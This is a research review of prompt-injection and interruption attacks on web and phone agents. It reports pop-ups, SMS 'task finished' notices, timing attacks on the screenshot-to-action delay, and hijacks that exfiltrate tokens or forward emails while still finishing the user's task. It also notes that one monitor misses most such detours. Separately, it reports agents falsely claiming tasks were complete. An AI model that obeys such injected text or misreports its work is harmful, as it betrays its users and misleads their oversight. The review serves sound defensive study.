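*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports average run lengths for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker can add only one notice per run. The agents fill in web forms across 150 tasks, with at most 12 actions per task. A second model acts as the attacker. It monitors the run and selects when to insert the notice.

This setup is quite different from a screenshot agent working on a real computer. The agents run on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and read the page as an accessibility tree without an image. A second model simulates the website by predicting the next page, and a third judges whether the agent has completed the task. The results are therefore better evidence for the pattern of the delay than for how large it would be in a multimodal agent.

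The figures below come from 12,600 runs by seven versions of the agent, from the untrained one to versions trained to resist attacks. The ranges cover three attackers.

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean actions per run | 7.41 | 7.76–8.05 |
| Runs reaching the 12-action limit | 3.7% | 13.0–17.3% |
| Runs ending with a message to the user | 97.2% | 84.7–88.6% |

The mean number of actions rose by only 5 to 9%, while the share of runs reaching the limit roughly quadrupled. Those runs account for most of the rise in the mean. Runs that ended before the limit averaged 7.2 actions without an attack and, judging by the published ranges, between 6.9 and 7.5 under attack. Most runs were therefore about as long as before, and a minority got stuck, usually because the agent repeatedly filled in the same field or clicked a control that the notice had named.

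Small as the rise in the mean was, the untrained agent's completion rate fell from 75% to 48%.

Some of the failures involved no delay. Hashmi and colleagues compared 9,449 pairs of runs with and without an attack, matching the agent, task and random seed. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent succeeded without the attack and failed with it. The reverse happened in 5.5%, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. In 13.4% of the pairs that went from success to failure, the agent took the same actions both times and only its final message differed. In one such case, the agent clicked "submit", the simulated page displayed a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent reported this to the user.

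The three attackers tried to insert a notice in only 67 to 81% of runs, so these averages also include many undisturbed runs. A stronger attacker, the frontier model Kimi-K3, tried to insert one in 98% of its runs against the untrained agent. That agent used up its 12 actions without a final message in 28.3% of runs and completed only 23% of the tasks. One well-chosen notice can evidently keep an agent from finishing before it reaches the action limit, even if the notice does not reappear at every step as the 2024 pop-up did.

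### Pop-ups against newer models

Nobody outside Anthropic can now repeat the whole 2024 experiment, because two of its five models belong to the Claude 3 family, which Anthropic has withdrawn from its API. Saban (2026) found this when planning a comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. Later tests use different pop-ups, tasks and definitions of success, and their results range from almost no effect to almost complete control of the agent.

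Models from early 2025 still did badly. Kerboua and colleagues ran 114 tasks on a forum website, with a pop-up whose malicious text appeared only in the accessibility tree and directed the agent to another web address. The attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 90% of tasks, against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 82% and against Qwen3-235B in all of them. Task success fell from 52% to zero for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 3% for Claude, both because the agents followed the malicious text and because this pop-up blocked the page.

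Later models differ widely in how well they resist pop-ups. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents on shopping sites with misleading pop-ups. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a violation rate of 62% under one system prompt and 41% under another. Personalising the pop-ups raised the rate under the first prompt to 100%, which fits the 2024 finding that a message tailored to the user works better. GPT-5.1 was largely robust to the pop-ups, but it failed to notice when a site changed its prices or redirected it to another domain.

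Saban wrote attacks by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. Pop-ups were one of five ways these attacks reached the agent. Saban also reran pop-up attacks from a benchmark called VPI-Bench, and the agent attempted the harmful action in 1 of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

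The zero is limited evidence that the newer model would resist the 2024 pop-up. In the same test environment, Saban's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in only 7% of single-step runs, whereas GPT-4o had clicked the 2024 pop-up in 62 to 96% of steps. The comparison is rough because Saban counted complete malicious actions, which are harder to obtain than a click. Still, it suggests that Saban's attacks were weaker, so a newer model's resistance to them doesn't show how it would respond to the 2024 pop-up, which restates the user's exact request and gives the position to click.

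Small models that people can run on their own hardware remain easy to divert. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a different team, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), criticise the 2024 design for using a single template with an explicit instruction to click and for ignoring what happens after the click. Their six pop-ups imitate ordinary requests, such as a check that the visitor is human or a notice that a session has expired. The wording is the same on every website and never mentions the user's task, and the button leads to a page or download that the attacker controls.

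With no defence in place, agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B and working from screenshots alone reached the attacker's page in 93% of runs and completed the attacker's goal, such as typing into a fake sign-in form, in 92%. When they also received a list of the page's controls, they reached the attacker's page in every run and completed the goal in 89%. The researchers then refined the pages against this model and tried the successful ones on two others, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. Both still reached the attacker's page in more than 86% of runs on average.

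An attacker didn't need to know the user's request for these pop-ups to work, which seems to contradict the 2024 result. The way the pages were built may explain part of the difference. Each pop-up sat on top of a static picture of the website, so its button was probably the only control that worked. The agent could continue the user's task only through the pop-up, and a working website would probably have produced fewer diversions.

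## Why do some injections make agents stop early?

If an agent accepts an injected message saying that its task is finished, it ends the run prematurely, either declaring the task finished or giving up before it is done. A pop-up that draws clicks instead adds steps to the run.

Agents are open to this because nobody tells them when the user's task is complete. At each step, the agent chooses either another action or a special action that ends the run. It can make up for a wasted step later, but it cannot recover from ending the run. Suppose a task needs ten steps and an injection has an independent 10% chance of working at each one. If it only wastes the step, the agent needs 11.1 steps on average instead of ten. If it makes the agent stop, the share of runs that end too early is

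$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

An agent could therefore ignore the message nine times out of ten and still fail most of its longer tasks.

### Text messages on a phone

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent such a message to agents operating an emulated Android phone. They used SMS notifications, which usually need no special set-up on the phone. A collapsed notification has room for about 40 characters, so the attack was one short sentence telling the agent to treat the task as finished. The sentence also appeared in the accessibility tree.

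The researchers ran three agents on 61 easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, such as adding a contact. I3A reads screenshots, T3A reads the text of the accessibility tree, and M3A reads both. A fourth agent, AppAgent, did 45 tasks in popular apps, using screenshots with numbered tags. Each agent ran on five models from 2024, so the results describe older models.

The table shows the AndroidWorld results when the notification was on the screen as the agent observed it. Each cell gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded, then the agent's task success rate in clean runs and under attack. The researchers count an attack as successful if the attacked run was shorter than the clean run.

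| Model | I3A, screenshots | M3A, screenshots and text | T3A, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59%; 54% → 34% | 59%; 61% → 39% | 29%; 53% → 43% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 26%; 33% → 18% | 18%; 38% → 19% | 34%; 31% → 26% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 75%; 16% → 11% | 81%; 13% → 12% | 11%; 3% → 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21%; 5% → 5% | 21%; 3% → 2% | 26%; 8% → 10% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 31%; 10% → 6% | 24%; 2% → 2% | 36%; 5% → 6% |

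GPT-4o with M3A completed 37 of the 61 tasks without the attack and 24 with it. Nearly twice as many of its failed tasks ended early under attack, which suggests that premature stops were a main cause of the drop. GLM-4V-Plus's runs shortened the most, by an average of 5.8 steps in I3A and 7.3 in M3A. A warning in the prompt to ignore unrelated notifications made little difference for most models.

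Some of the damage occurred without agents believing the message. Qwen-VL-Max lost half of its successes with M3A, although only 18% of its runs became shorter. Chen and colleagues found that it could recognise the message as hostile. On the app tasks, none of GLM-4V-Plus's runs became shorter, but its success rate fell from 20% to 11%. The researchers suspect that the notification covered controls the agent needed. They found that the notification bar took up an average of 13.4% of the screen on Android phones, compared with 1.2% on a laptop.

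The clean runs had no notification, so comparing against them cannot separate the effect of the banner from the effect of its wording. Runs with a harmless text message would have shown how much damage the banner alone causes, much as the blank box did in the pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues.

### Is a shorter run a successful attack?

In the notation used for step counts, the attack success rate in this study is

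$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[T_i^{\text{attack}} < T_i^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

Any shorter run counts, even if the agent completed the task and took only one step fewer. The formula doesn't measure whether the agent accepted the message, or even whether it stopped prematurely.

It also has no allowance for chance. If a tester ran the same task twice with no attack, the second run would be shorter than the first with probability

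$$P(T' < T) = \frac{1 - P(T' = T)}{2}$$

If the two runs had the same length in a fifth of tasks, an attack with no effect would have a "success rate" of about 40%. Chen and colleagues don't describe any repeat runs that would show how often this happens. Eleven of the fifteen rates in the table are 36% or lower, so on this measure alone they could be ordinary variation.

Chance alone would produce a rate of at most 50% on average, and GLM-4V-Plus's 75% and 81% are far above that. GPT-4o's 59% is weaker evidence, because a rate that high could occur by chance across 61 tasks if ties were rare. The better evidence for GPT-4o is that it completed fewer tasks and ended more of them early. Running every clean task a second time and counting how often the second run was shorter would have given all fifteen rates a proper baseline.

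### Success without any work

GLM-4V-Plus with M3A had shorter runs in 81% of tasks, but its success rate barely changed. This is partly because some AndroidWorld tasks required a setting that the emulated phone already had, such as Wi-Fi switched on or Bluetooth switched off. On those tasks, the benchmark recorded a success even if the agent stopped immediately without doing anything.

When Chen and colleagues removed these successes, which they identified by their length of one step, GLM-4V-Plus's success rate under attack fell from 12% to 3%. They left the clean rate at 13%. If any of the clean successes should also have been removed, the corrected figures overstate the attack's effect.

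With T3A, some success rates rose under attack. GLM-4V-Plus's rose from 3% to 8%, or from two tasks to five. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent had misjudged the state of the phone and got stuck in a loop, which the message ended. This can help only if the agent has already done the work, so that the attacker's message happens to be true. The agent must also have been going to spoil the work by continuing, or never declare it finished.

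In an appendix, they explain the rise differently, calling it an "illusory improvement". They say small changes are to be expected when an agent completes so few tasks, and that most of T3A's recorded successes came from settings that were already correct. But removing the one-step successes left GLM-4V-Plus's 8% unchanged, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The agent may have taken a few useless steps before it stopped, in which case the correction would have missed those runs. The rise is only three tasks, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

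### The delay between observation and action

Chen and colleagues also tested a second weakness, which does not depend on persuading the model. An agent takes a screenshot, the model reasons about it for several seconds, and only then does the agent act. If the screen changes in the meantime, a sensible click can land on the wrong thing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, state the condition as

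$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Here $s_c$ is the state of the page when the agent checks it, $s_u$ is the state when the agent uses what it learned, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The agent issues the action it planned, but the action now has a different target.

In the phone study, the models' average reasoning time ranged from about 3 to 12 seconds across models and task sets. Triggering a notification took about 1.2 seconds, so it could easily arrive while the model was reasoning. In one run, GPT-4o had decided to press a save button, but a notification appeared before the tap. The tap hit the notification instead, and the phone opened the messaging app. The agent's next screenshot would show the attacker's message in full, so a misdirected tap can also lead the agent to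 stop early.

With M3A, GPT-4o tapped a notification by mistake in 25% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 61% to 34%. That 27-point fall is slightly larger than the share of tasks with a mistaken tap, so the taps cannot account for all of it. The notification's wording, the controls it covered and chance could each have contributed.

Combining a visible notification with one timed to arrive while the agent was reasoning lowered GPT-4o's success rate further, to 20%. The study's headline attack success rate, 93%, also comes from the combined attack, used against GLM-4V-Plus with M3A. That agent's task success rate fell only from 13% to 11%, or to 2% after correcting for empty successes. The 93% counts every task with either a shorter run or a mistaken tap, so it is a poor measure of how many tasks the attack caused to fail.

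With newer models, the screen still has time to change between the screenshot and the agent's action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured delays of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds, averaging 6.5 seconds, in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

The delay also causes problems when there is no attacker. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent is about to click. A person would notice the advertisement and wait, but the agent clicks it and leaves the page. Prices can also change and one-time codes can expire during the delay. An agent that keeps retrying an expired code may run indefinitely instead of stopping early.

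Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found the weakness in agents of various designs. Browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while an agent thinks. Checking the page again immediately before acting shortens the time in which it can change unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

### False completion without an attacker

Agents often declare unfinished tasks complete even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks from a system that divides computer work among several agents. In 111 of them (89%), the system reported success although the final result was wrong. In the other 14, it reported failure or ran out of its allowance.

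*VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a desktop agent with a component designed to prevent false completion. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 77.5% of OSWorld tasks, but false completion remained its most common failure. Agents can also mistake dismissing a dialog for finishing the task.

A message that the task is finished therefore pushes agents toward a mistake they already make. Because agents also stop early without an attack, a count of premature stops under attack proves little about the injection's effect without the same count from clean runs.

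### False confirmations on websites

A false message is more convincing when it appears just after the agent has tried to do what the user asked. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built such messages, among other faults, into seven imitation websites for email, shopping, travel and other everyday uses. The website confirms a request, sometimes with a "Saved" banner, but stores nothing. After a set number of false confirmations, it starts working properly, so an agent that checks the result and tries again can still complete the task.

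The researchers ran 519 tasks twice, once on the normal website and once with a fault. They scored each run by the data the website had stored at the end, so an agent got no credit for claiming success. Six of their agents read the page as text and ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three others worked from screenshots alone.

The text-based agents failed 70% of the 504 runs that included a false confirmation, with rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. Some of these failures had other causes, since the same six agents failed about 44% of all 519 tasks on the normal websites. The effect is easier to isolate in a smaller group of tasks where a silent failure to save was the only obstacle. The success rate there fell by 51.5 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for tasks where the only obstacle was a set of lookalike items. Yin and colleagues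 caution that they did not assign tasks to these groups at random.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and ended the run at step 5 without looking at the order. In another, the user wanted it to sell one shareholding and buy another with the proceeds. The trading site first returned errors, then accepted the orders and showed them as "pending". The agent reported that it had placed both orders successfully, although neither trade had gone through. The text-based agents had instructions to verify that the task was complete before reporting it.

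Across all the faults, 75% of the text-based agents' classified failures were what Yin and colleagues call belief failures, in which the agent itself ended the run before making every change the task required. Between 54% and 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed. The agent's belief is inferred from its behaviour, since a run can fall into this class even if the agent never claimed success.

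The 40-action step limit had little to do with these failures, because fewer than 1% of the text-based agents' runs reached it.

By contrast, the three agents working from screenshots alone declared only 38 to 51% of their runs finished, and two of them failed mainly by repeating an action that achieved nothing. When they declared a run finished, they were wrong 65 to 94% of the time. False confirmations currently matter less for these agents because many of their runs never get far enough to produce one.

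Yin and colleagues then tested three text-based agents with zero to three false confirmations. Each agent's success rate fell steadily as the number rose. An agent that never checked its work would be as likely to fail after one false confirmation as after three, so the steady fall suggests that agents sometimes notice a false confirmation and try again, but that fewer persist through several.

Yin and colleagues also repeated parts of their experiment, so their results are less likely to be due to chance than those of the phone study. They tested two agents on 56 tasks with three different sets of starting data. The faults lowered success in all six combinations of agent and starting data, and in five the drop was larger than chance would readily explain. These repeats covered the whole range of faults, not just false confirmations.

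People coped better than the agents with the same kinds of faults. On 140 of the tasks, participants' first-attempt success rate fell by 10 points, from 76% to 66%, while the text-based agents lost 18 to 28 points across the full set. The participants took more actions and more time, as checking a doubtful confirmation requires.

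## Can an agent be diverted and still finish the user's task?

An agent can follow an injected request for a few steps, then return to the user's task and complete it. In the *WebTrap* study, Liu and colleagues gave an agent 24 short web tasks, all of which it completed when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed 22 of the tasks and did everything the attacker wanted in 12 of the 24 runs, so it must have done both in at least ten.

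### Detours of one page or several

Before building their full attack, Liu and colleagues tested whether a simple message could divert an agent and whether the agent would then return to its route. They built imitation websites as branching trees of pages. The agent starts at the top page and has to answer a question using information that appears on only one page, several clicks down. On a travel site, for example, it has to find the page where guests can ask for separate cooking utensils. Each page has at most two ways forward and a button to go back, and the agent may not use a search box or type an address.

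This layout is much simpler than a real website, but it lets the researchers set the task's length and see immediately when the agent leaves its route. Their main model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (2025), accepts only text, so the results apply to screenshot agents only by analogy.

The researchers placed a fixed message partway down a page. One version was a request for the agent to visit a neighbouring page, come straight back and carry on. The other was a request for a longer detour, along a named path through several pages and back. Both detours were harmless. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, with the answer the user wanted either 6 or 10 clicks from the start.

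At both depths, the agent completed each kind of detour in some runs and returned to its original path. It completed the longer detours less often than the one-page detours, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of a request with several steps. Small chances of error add up over several clicks. If an agent follows each click of a detour with an independent probability of 95%, it completes a one-page detour, with one click out and one back, 90% of the time. It completes a four-page detour, which takes eight clicks, only 66% of the time.

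The scoring probably also contributed to the lower hijacking rate for long detours. A run counted as hijacked only if the agent completed the whole detour. An agent that followed three of the four pages and then turned back counted as "unaffected", the same as one that ignored the message. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that fewer agents started the long detours.

### Runs that served both the user and the attacker

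The full attack had harmful goals, such as creating an access token for a code repository and sending it to an outside address. It presented the attacker's goal as something the agent had to do before continuing with the user's task. The agent could complete these goals only in the restricted area, which no user task required.

The researchers ran 42 tasks three times at each of two lengths and recorded whether the agent completed each goal within the same run.

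| | Answer 10 clicks away | Answer 8 clicks away |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals completed | 60 runs (48%) | 30 runs (24%) |
| Only the attacker's goal | 12 runs (10%) | 33 runs (26%) |
| Only the user's task | 42 runs (33%) | 32 runs (25%) |
| Neither | 12 runs (10%) | 31 runs (25%) |

In the longer tasks, the agent completed the user's task in 83% of the runs where the attack succeeded and in 78% of the runs where it failed. In the shorter tasks, the figures were 48% and 51%. A user who saw the finished task would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the attack had worked.

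The attack lowered the agent's success rate from 95% (40 of 42 tasks) at each length to 81% on the longer tasks and 49% on the shorter ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent did badly on the shorter tasks because it was already less reliable at them. That can explain little, since the combined success rates without the attack were the same at both lengths.

Agents can apparently also return to the user's task after a cruder attack tells them to drop it. One older method overrides the user's request, for instance by claiming that the user has changed their mind. In the longer tasks, it achieved the attacker's goal in 21 of 126 runs, and the agent still completed the user's task in 11 of those 21.

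Detours interfered more with the user's task when the attacker's goal had less in common with it. In a second environment, the agent searched folders, and the attacker wanted it to find a sensitive file and email its contents, using a mail tool the user's task never needed. The agent did this in 5 of 20 single runs. It completed 8 of the users' tasks, compared with 19 without an attack.

A detour also makes the run longer. On the websites, hijacked runs averaged 16.6 steps, compared with 9.9 for unaffected runs. The comparison is rough, because the runs were not paired and only about a tenth of them were unaffected. Someone who knew how long a task normally takes might still notice the extra steps, but not from the result alone.

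The attack worked on four other models from 2025, which completed the attacker's goal in 50 to 92% of tasks. Liu and colleagues did not test any models from 2026. Their attacker could place text on up to three pages along a planned route, which is more access than someone who can post a single comment has.

### Three patterns of diversion

Two runs can have the same outcome even though the diversion happened at different times. To capture the timing, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, give every step of a run one of four labels. A step is benign (B) if it serves the user's task and hijacked (H) if it serves the attacker's goal. It is an injection point (I) if it brings in an injected instruction that the agent later acts on, and a failed injection (F) if the agent refuses the instruction. They then define three patterns of successful attack:

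$$\text{full hijack: } B^+\,I\,H^+$$

$$\text{partial hijack: } B^+\,I\,H^{\{1,2\}}\,B^+$$

$$\text{delayed execution: } B^+\,I\,B^+\,H\,B^+$$

The plus sign means "one or more", and $\{1,2\}$ means "one or two". In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. Partial hijacks and delayed execution are detours. In a partial hijack, the agent follows the attacker for one or two steps, recognises the mistake and returns to the user's task. In delayed execution, the agent reads the injection, continues the user's task, takes one step for the attacker and then resumes the task.

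Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a hotel's check-in time and put it in the calendar. Without an attack, the agent takes four steps: open the booking email, open the hotel's page, open the calendar and add the time. Now suppose an attacker places a notice on the hotel's page with instructions for the agent to forward the booking email to an outside address and then delete the sent copy. The attack counts as successful once the agent forwards the email.

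| | Full hijack | Partial hijack | Delayed execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Opens the booking email (B) | Opens the booking email (B) | Opens the booking email (B) |
| Step 2 | Opens the hotel's page, which has the notice (I) | Opens the hotel's page, which has the notice (I) | Opens the hotel's page, which has the notice (I) |
| Step 3 | Forwards the email (H) | Forwards the email (H) | Opens the calendar (B) |
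| Step 4 | Deletes the sent copy (H) and stops | Realises its mistake and opens the calendar (B) | Forwards the email (H) |
| Step 5 | – | Adds the check-in time (B) | Adds the check-in time (B) |
| Total steps | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Diverted steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| User's task completed | No | Yes | Yes |

The success rate under attack would reveal only the full hijack, because the agent still completed the user's task in the partial hijack and the delayed execution. Those two runs each took one step more than the clean run, so they are the only ones the step count would reveal. The full hijack took four steps, the same as the clean run, because the agent did the attacker's work instead of the user's. The task-level attack success rate counts all three runs. The four-outcome classification puts both the partial hijack and the delayed execution under "both goals completed".

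The step-level attack success rate depends on when the tester considers the injection present. If it must be visible on the screen, only step 3 counts, when the agent looks at the hotel's page and chooses what to do next. The agent obeys at that step in the full and partial hijacks, but in delayed execution it obeys one step later, so the step-level rate for that run would be zero even though the agent forwarded the email. A tester could instead count every step after the agent has read the notice, since the text may remain in its context. The rates would then be 100% for the full hijack and 33% for each of the other two runs.

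### What the AgentDrift counts mean

The *AgentDrift* corpus contains 3,136 full hijacks, 1,500 partial hijacks and 900 delayed executions, but these counts do not show how often each pattern occurs in practice. Pinjari and Saint-Germain set a quota for each pattern and told a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which one to write. No agent was attacked, because the model wrote each run in one go, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool outputs and the labels.

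The plan was to generate 3,600 full hijacks, 720 in each of five areas of work: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The banking agent had no tool for sending messages, yet the model kept writing attacks in which the agent forwarded an email. A checking program rejected those runs, and the process reached its rejection limit after producing only 256 valid banking runs. The total of 3,136 therefore partly reflects the tools available in the banking scenario.

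The checking program also confirmed that the required labels were present. In a later check of the whole corpus, every run followed its pattern exactly. In a manual audit of 1,200 runs, 99.6% were correctly labelled. The same language model reviewed its own work poorly, approving only 3.6% of the full hijacks. It sometimes rejected them for having labels in the wrong order, although the order was always correct.

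The corpus is more useful for comparing how easy the patterns are to detect. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on features such as the number of steps, suspicious words and messages to outside addresses. It flagged 88% of full hijacks, 23% of delayed executions and 8% of partial hijacks. It also flagged 10.5% of runs with no attack, so it was no better than chance at spotting partial hijacks. Real runs may differ, but a monitor that does well on full hijacks could still miss most detours.

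The corpus has no runs in which an agent is diverted but doesn't finish the attacker's task, although this outcome is common. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, in an earlier benchmark called WASP, simple injections diverted web agents in 17 to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's whole goal in at most 16%. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add such runs to the corpus.

### What recovery requires

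To resume the task, an agent must keep track of the user's original goal, which can be difficult even after a harmless interruption. Agents in the *WebTrap* experiments often managed this, but they had not necessarily recovered from the attack, because the injected text included an instruction to return to the task. They could follow it without noticing that anything was wrong. An agent that hasn't noticed the attack has no reason to warn the user or repair the damage.

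Recovery also requires the agent to recognise that it has deviated. Liu and colleagues tested a related ability in the folder environment by showing the agent a record of earlier steps that led either toward the right file or down a wrong branch. They measured whether the agent could tell which, and how likely it was to continue along the same path. The agent was more likely to continue when the path was deeper, whether the path was right or wrong.

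Deeper in the tree, the agent became better at recognising wrong paths but worse at recognising right ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to file names, which differ more clearly at greater depth. But the agent could also have produced both results by answering "wrong" more often, without getting any better at telling right paths from wrong ones. In either case, the agent still followed the path despite doubting it.

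In *AgentDrift*'s partial hijacks, the agent recognizes the problem because Pinjari and Saint-Germain required its reasoning to name what had gone wrong. These recoveries are scripted, so they cannot show how often real agents recover.

Finally, the agent has to undo what it did for the attacker, where possible. It can revoke an access token, although someone may already have used it. It cannot take back a forwarded email, so in the hotel example the best it can do is tell the user. The *AgentDrift* labels don't capture this difference, because a step counts as benign once the agent is working for the user again, even if the earlier damage remains.

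Repairs also take time. If the task needs $k$ steps and the agent spends $d$ steps on the diversion, $r$ on getting back and $u$ on undoing the effects, the run takes

$$T = k + d + r + u$$

steps. Suppose a ten-step task has a limit of 15 steps, and the agent spends two steps on a diversion and two on getting back. If it leaves the damage alone, it finishes in 14 steps and the test records a success. If it spends two more steps revoking a token before it resumes the task, it needs 16 and the test records a failure. A test that scores only the user's task would therefore favour the agent that left the attacker's token in place.

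## Do ordinary interruptions divert agents too?

Ordinary interruptions, such as update prompts, adverts and text messages, also divert agents, and some agents' success rates fall by half or more. How much more an attacker's wording diverts them depends on the model. In a small test by Ma and colleagues, such wording raised the share of pop-ups that GPT-4o followed from 5% to 40%. It made little difference to GLM-4V, a weaker model that already followed 60% of ordinary pop-ups.

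### First reactions to a distracting screen

The study by Ma and colleagues first appeared in 2024 and was formally published in 2025. Its ten models date from that period or earlier, so the figures describe older models. The researchers built 1,198 screenshots, each containing a distraction. They gave the agent a goal and one screenshot and asked for its next action, so the study measured first reactions rather than whole runs.

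In 662 of the screenshots, a box covered the homepage of an online shop the user wanted to browse. Another 250 showed Google results with one invented result among the genuine ones, and 176 showed recommended products, one of them invented. The remaining 110 showed a Discord chat in which other people's messages gave directions for something the user had not asked for. These messages were not malicious, but they resemble an injection more than an ordinary interruption does.

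The researchers prompted the agents in three ways. With the direct prompt, the agent just named an action. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it listed the possible actions on the screen before choosing one. With action annotations, the researchers supplied the list without saying which actions were distractions.

With the direct prompt, the average share of distracted actions across the four scenarios ranged from 7% for SeeClick to 28% for GLM-4V. It was 9% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SeeClick's share was low partly because 47% of its answers didn't match any possible action on the screen.

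The table shows the results for pop-ups. Each cell gives the percentages of gold, distracted and invalid actions.

| Model | Direct prompt | Agent lists the actions | Researchers list the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 / 7 / 7 | 38 / 16 / 46 | 73 / 26 / 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77 / 12 / 11 | 43 / 17 / 40 | 78 / 22 / 0 |
| GLM-4V | 4 / 59 / 36 | 6 / 62 / 31 | 11 / 57 / 31 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2 / 22 / 76 | 7 / 55 / 38 | 15 / 72 / 12 |

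Ma and colleagues conclude that helping an agent perceive its options doesn't prevent distraction and sometimes makes it worse. The GPT-4o results support this, since the distracted share of its valid actions rose from 7% to 26% when the researchers gave it a list of its options. LLaVA's distracted actions rose from 22% to 72% of all its answers, but fell from 93% to 83% of its valid actions. LLaVA had been just as easy to distract without the list, but usually failed to give a usable answer.

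The list also helped in some cases. On the search pages, it cut GLM-4V's distracted actions from 36% to 3%.

Every screenshot in this dataset contained a distraction, so we can't tell from the results how many of the distracted actions would have been correct without it. An agent that clicks a fake search result may just be bad at choosing search results.

### What an attacker adds

The same study directly compares ordinary and hostile pop-ups, each with one button to accept and one to reject. The attacker knew the user's goal. One method reworded the accept button so that it seemed to fit both that goal and the offer in the box. Another gave the reject button emotionally loaded wording, as some apps do when a user tries to leave.

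| Pop-up | GPT-4o, distracted | GLM-4V, distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 60% |
| Reworded accept button | 39% | 58% |
| Reworded reject button | 33% | 71% |
| Both reworded | 40% | 67% |

GPT-4o nearly always closed an ordinary box, so most of its distraction in the attacked runs required an attacker. GLM-4V hardly needed one.

The attacks used only eight goals. Judging by the published percentages, the ordinary figures come from 220 screens, and the other figures each come from 24 to 45. GPT-4o's increase is too large to be chance, but GLM-4V's changes could easily be chance.

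### Interruptions on a working phone

Later benchmarks interrupt agents during complete tasks. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues ran eight open-source agents on the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, with and without a disturbance. They assigned each task one disturbance, which was the same for every agent. Ten of the 24 types of disturbance were interruptions such as adverts, permission dialogs and notifications. The others changed the display or interfered with the agent's actions.

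Overall success rates fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. On the tasks with interruptions, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's success rate fell from 61% to 35%, and its runs became 2.3 steps longer on average. Changes to the display, such as a dark theme or a rotated screen, lowered its success rate less (57% to 43%) but added more steps (7.1 per run). Agents often kept clicking where a button would have been before the display changed.

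Among the interruptions that lowered every reported model's success rate, message notifications had the largest effect. Average success across six models fell from 73% to 13%, and the largest version of GUI-Owl-1.5 fell from 100% to zero. But each model's success rates are multiples of 20%, so they probably come from only five tasks. The researchers also singled out this type of interruption because it affected all six models, and selecting results that way favours extreme ones.

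Liu, Da and colleagues read through the failed runs and found that agents often treated an interruption as part of their task. In one example, the user asked GUI-Owl-32B to record and save an audio clip, which it did when nothing interrupted it. When a security pop-up appeared, the agent clicked through to the phone's security centre, got stuck in the settings and never completed the recording. Other agents closed the interruption and declared the user's task complete without starting it.

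### Interruptions with consequences

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, also tested interruptions on Android, using 152 tasks in eight popular apps. Their program monitors the text on the screen and inserts an interruption when it detects a suitable page. The agent's response affects what happens next. For example, accepting a map app's request for the phone's location opens the settings, while refusing closes the app. In either case, the agent has to find its way back.

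The paper reports success with and without interruptions, along with a "robust success rate":

$$\text{robust success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks completed both with and without the interruption}}{\text{tasks completed without it}}$$

Converting the published percentages into numbers of tasks shows how many each agent lost and gained.

| Model | Completed without interruption | Completed with interruption | Lost | Gained |
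|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

When interrupted, GPT-4o failed 35 tasks that it had completed without an interruption, about a third of the total, so its robust success rate was 67%. It also completed 22 tasks that it had failed without an interruption. A low-battery warning is unlikely to help an agent, so most of these gains are probably ordinary variation between runs, and some of the 35 losses must be too. The net loss of 13 tasks is therefore a safer measure of the damage. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost 55 tasks and gained only five, so chance can explain little of its decline.

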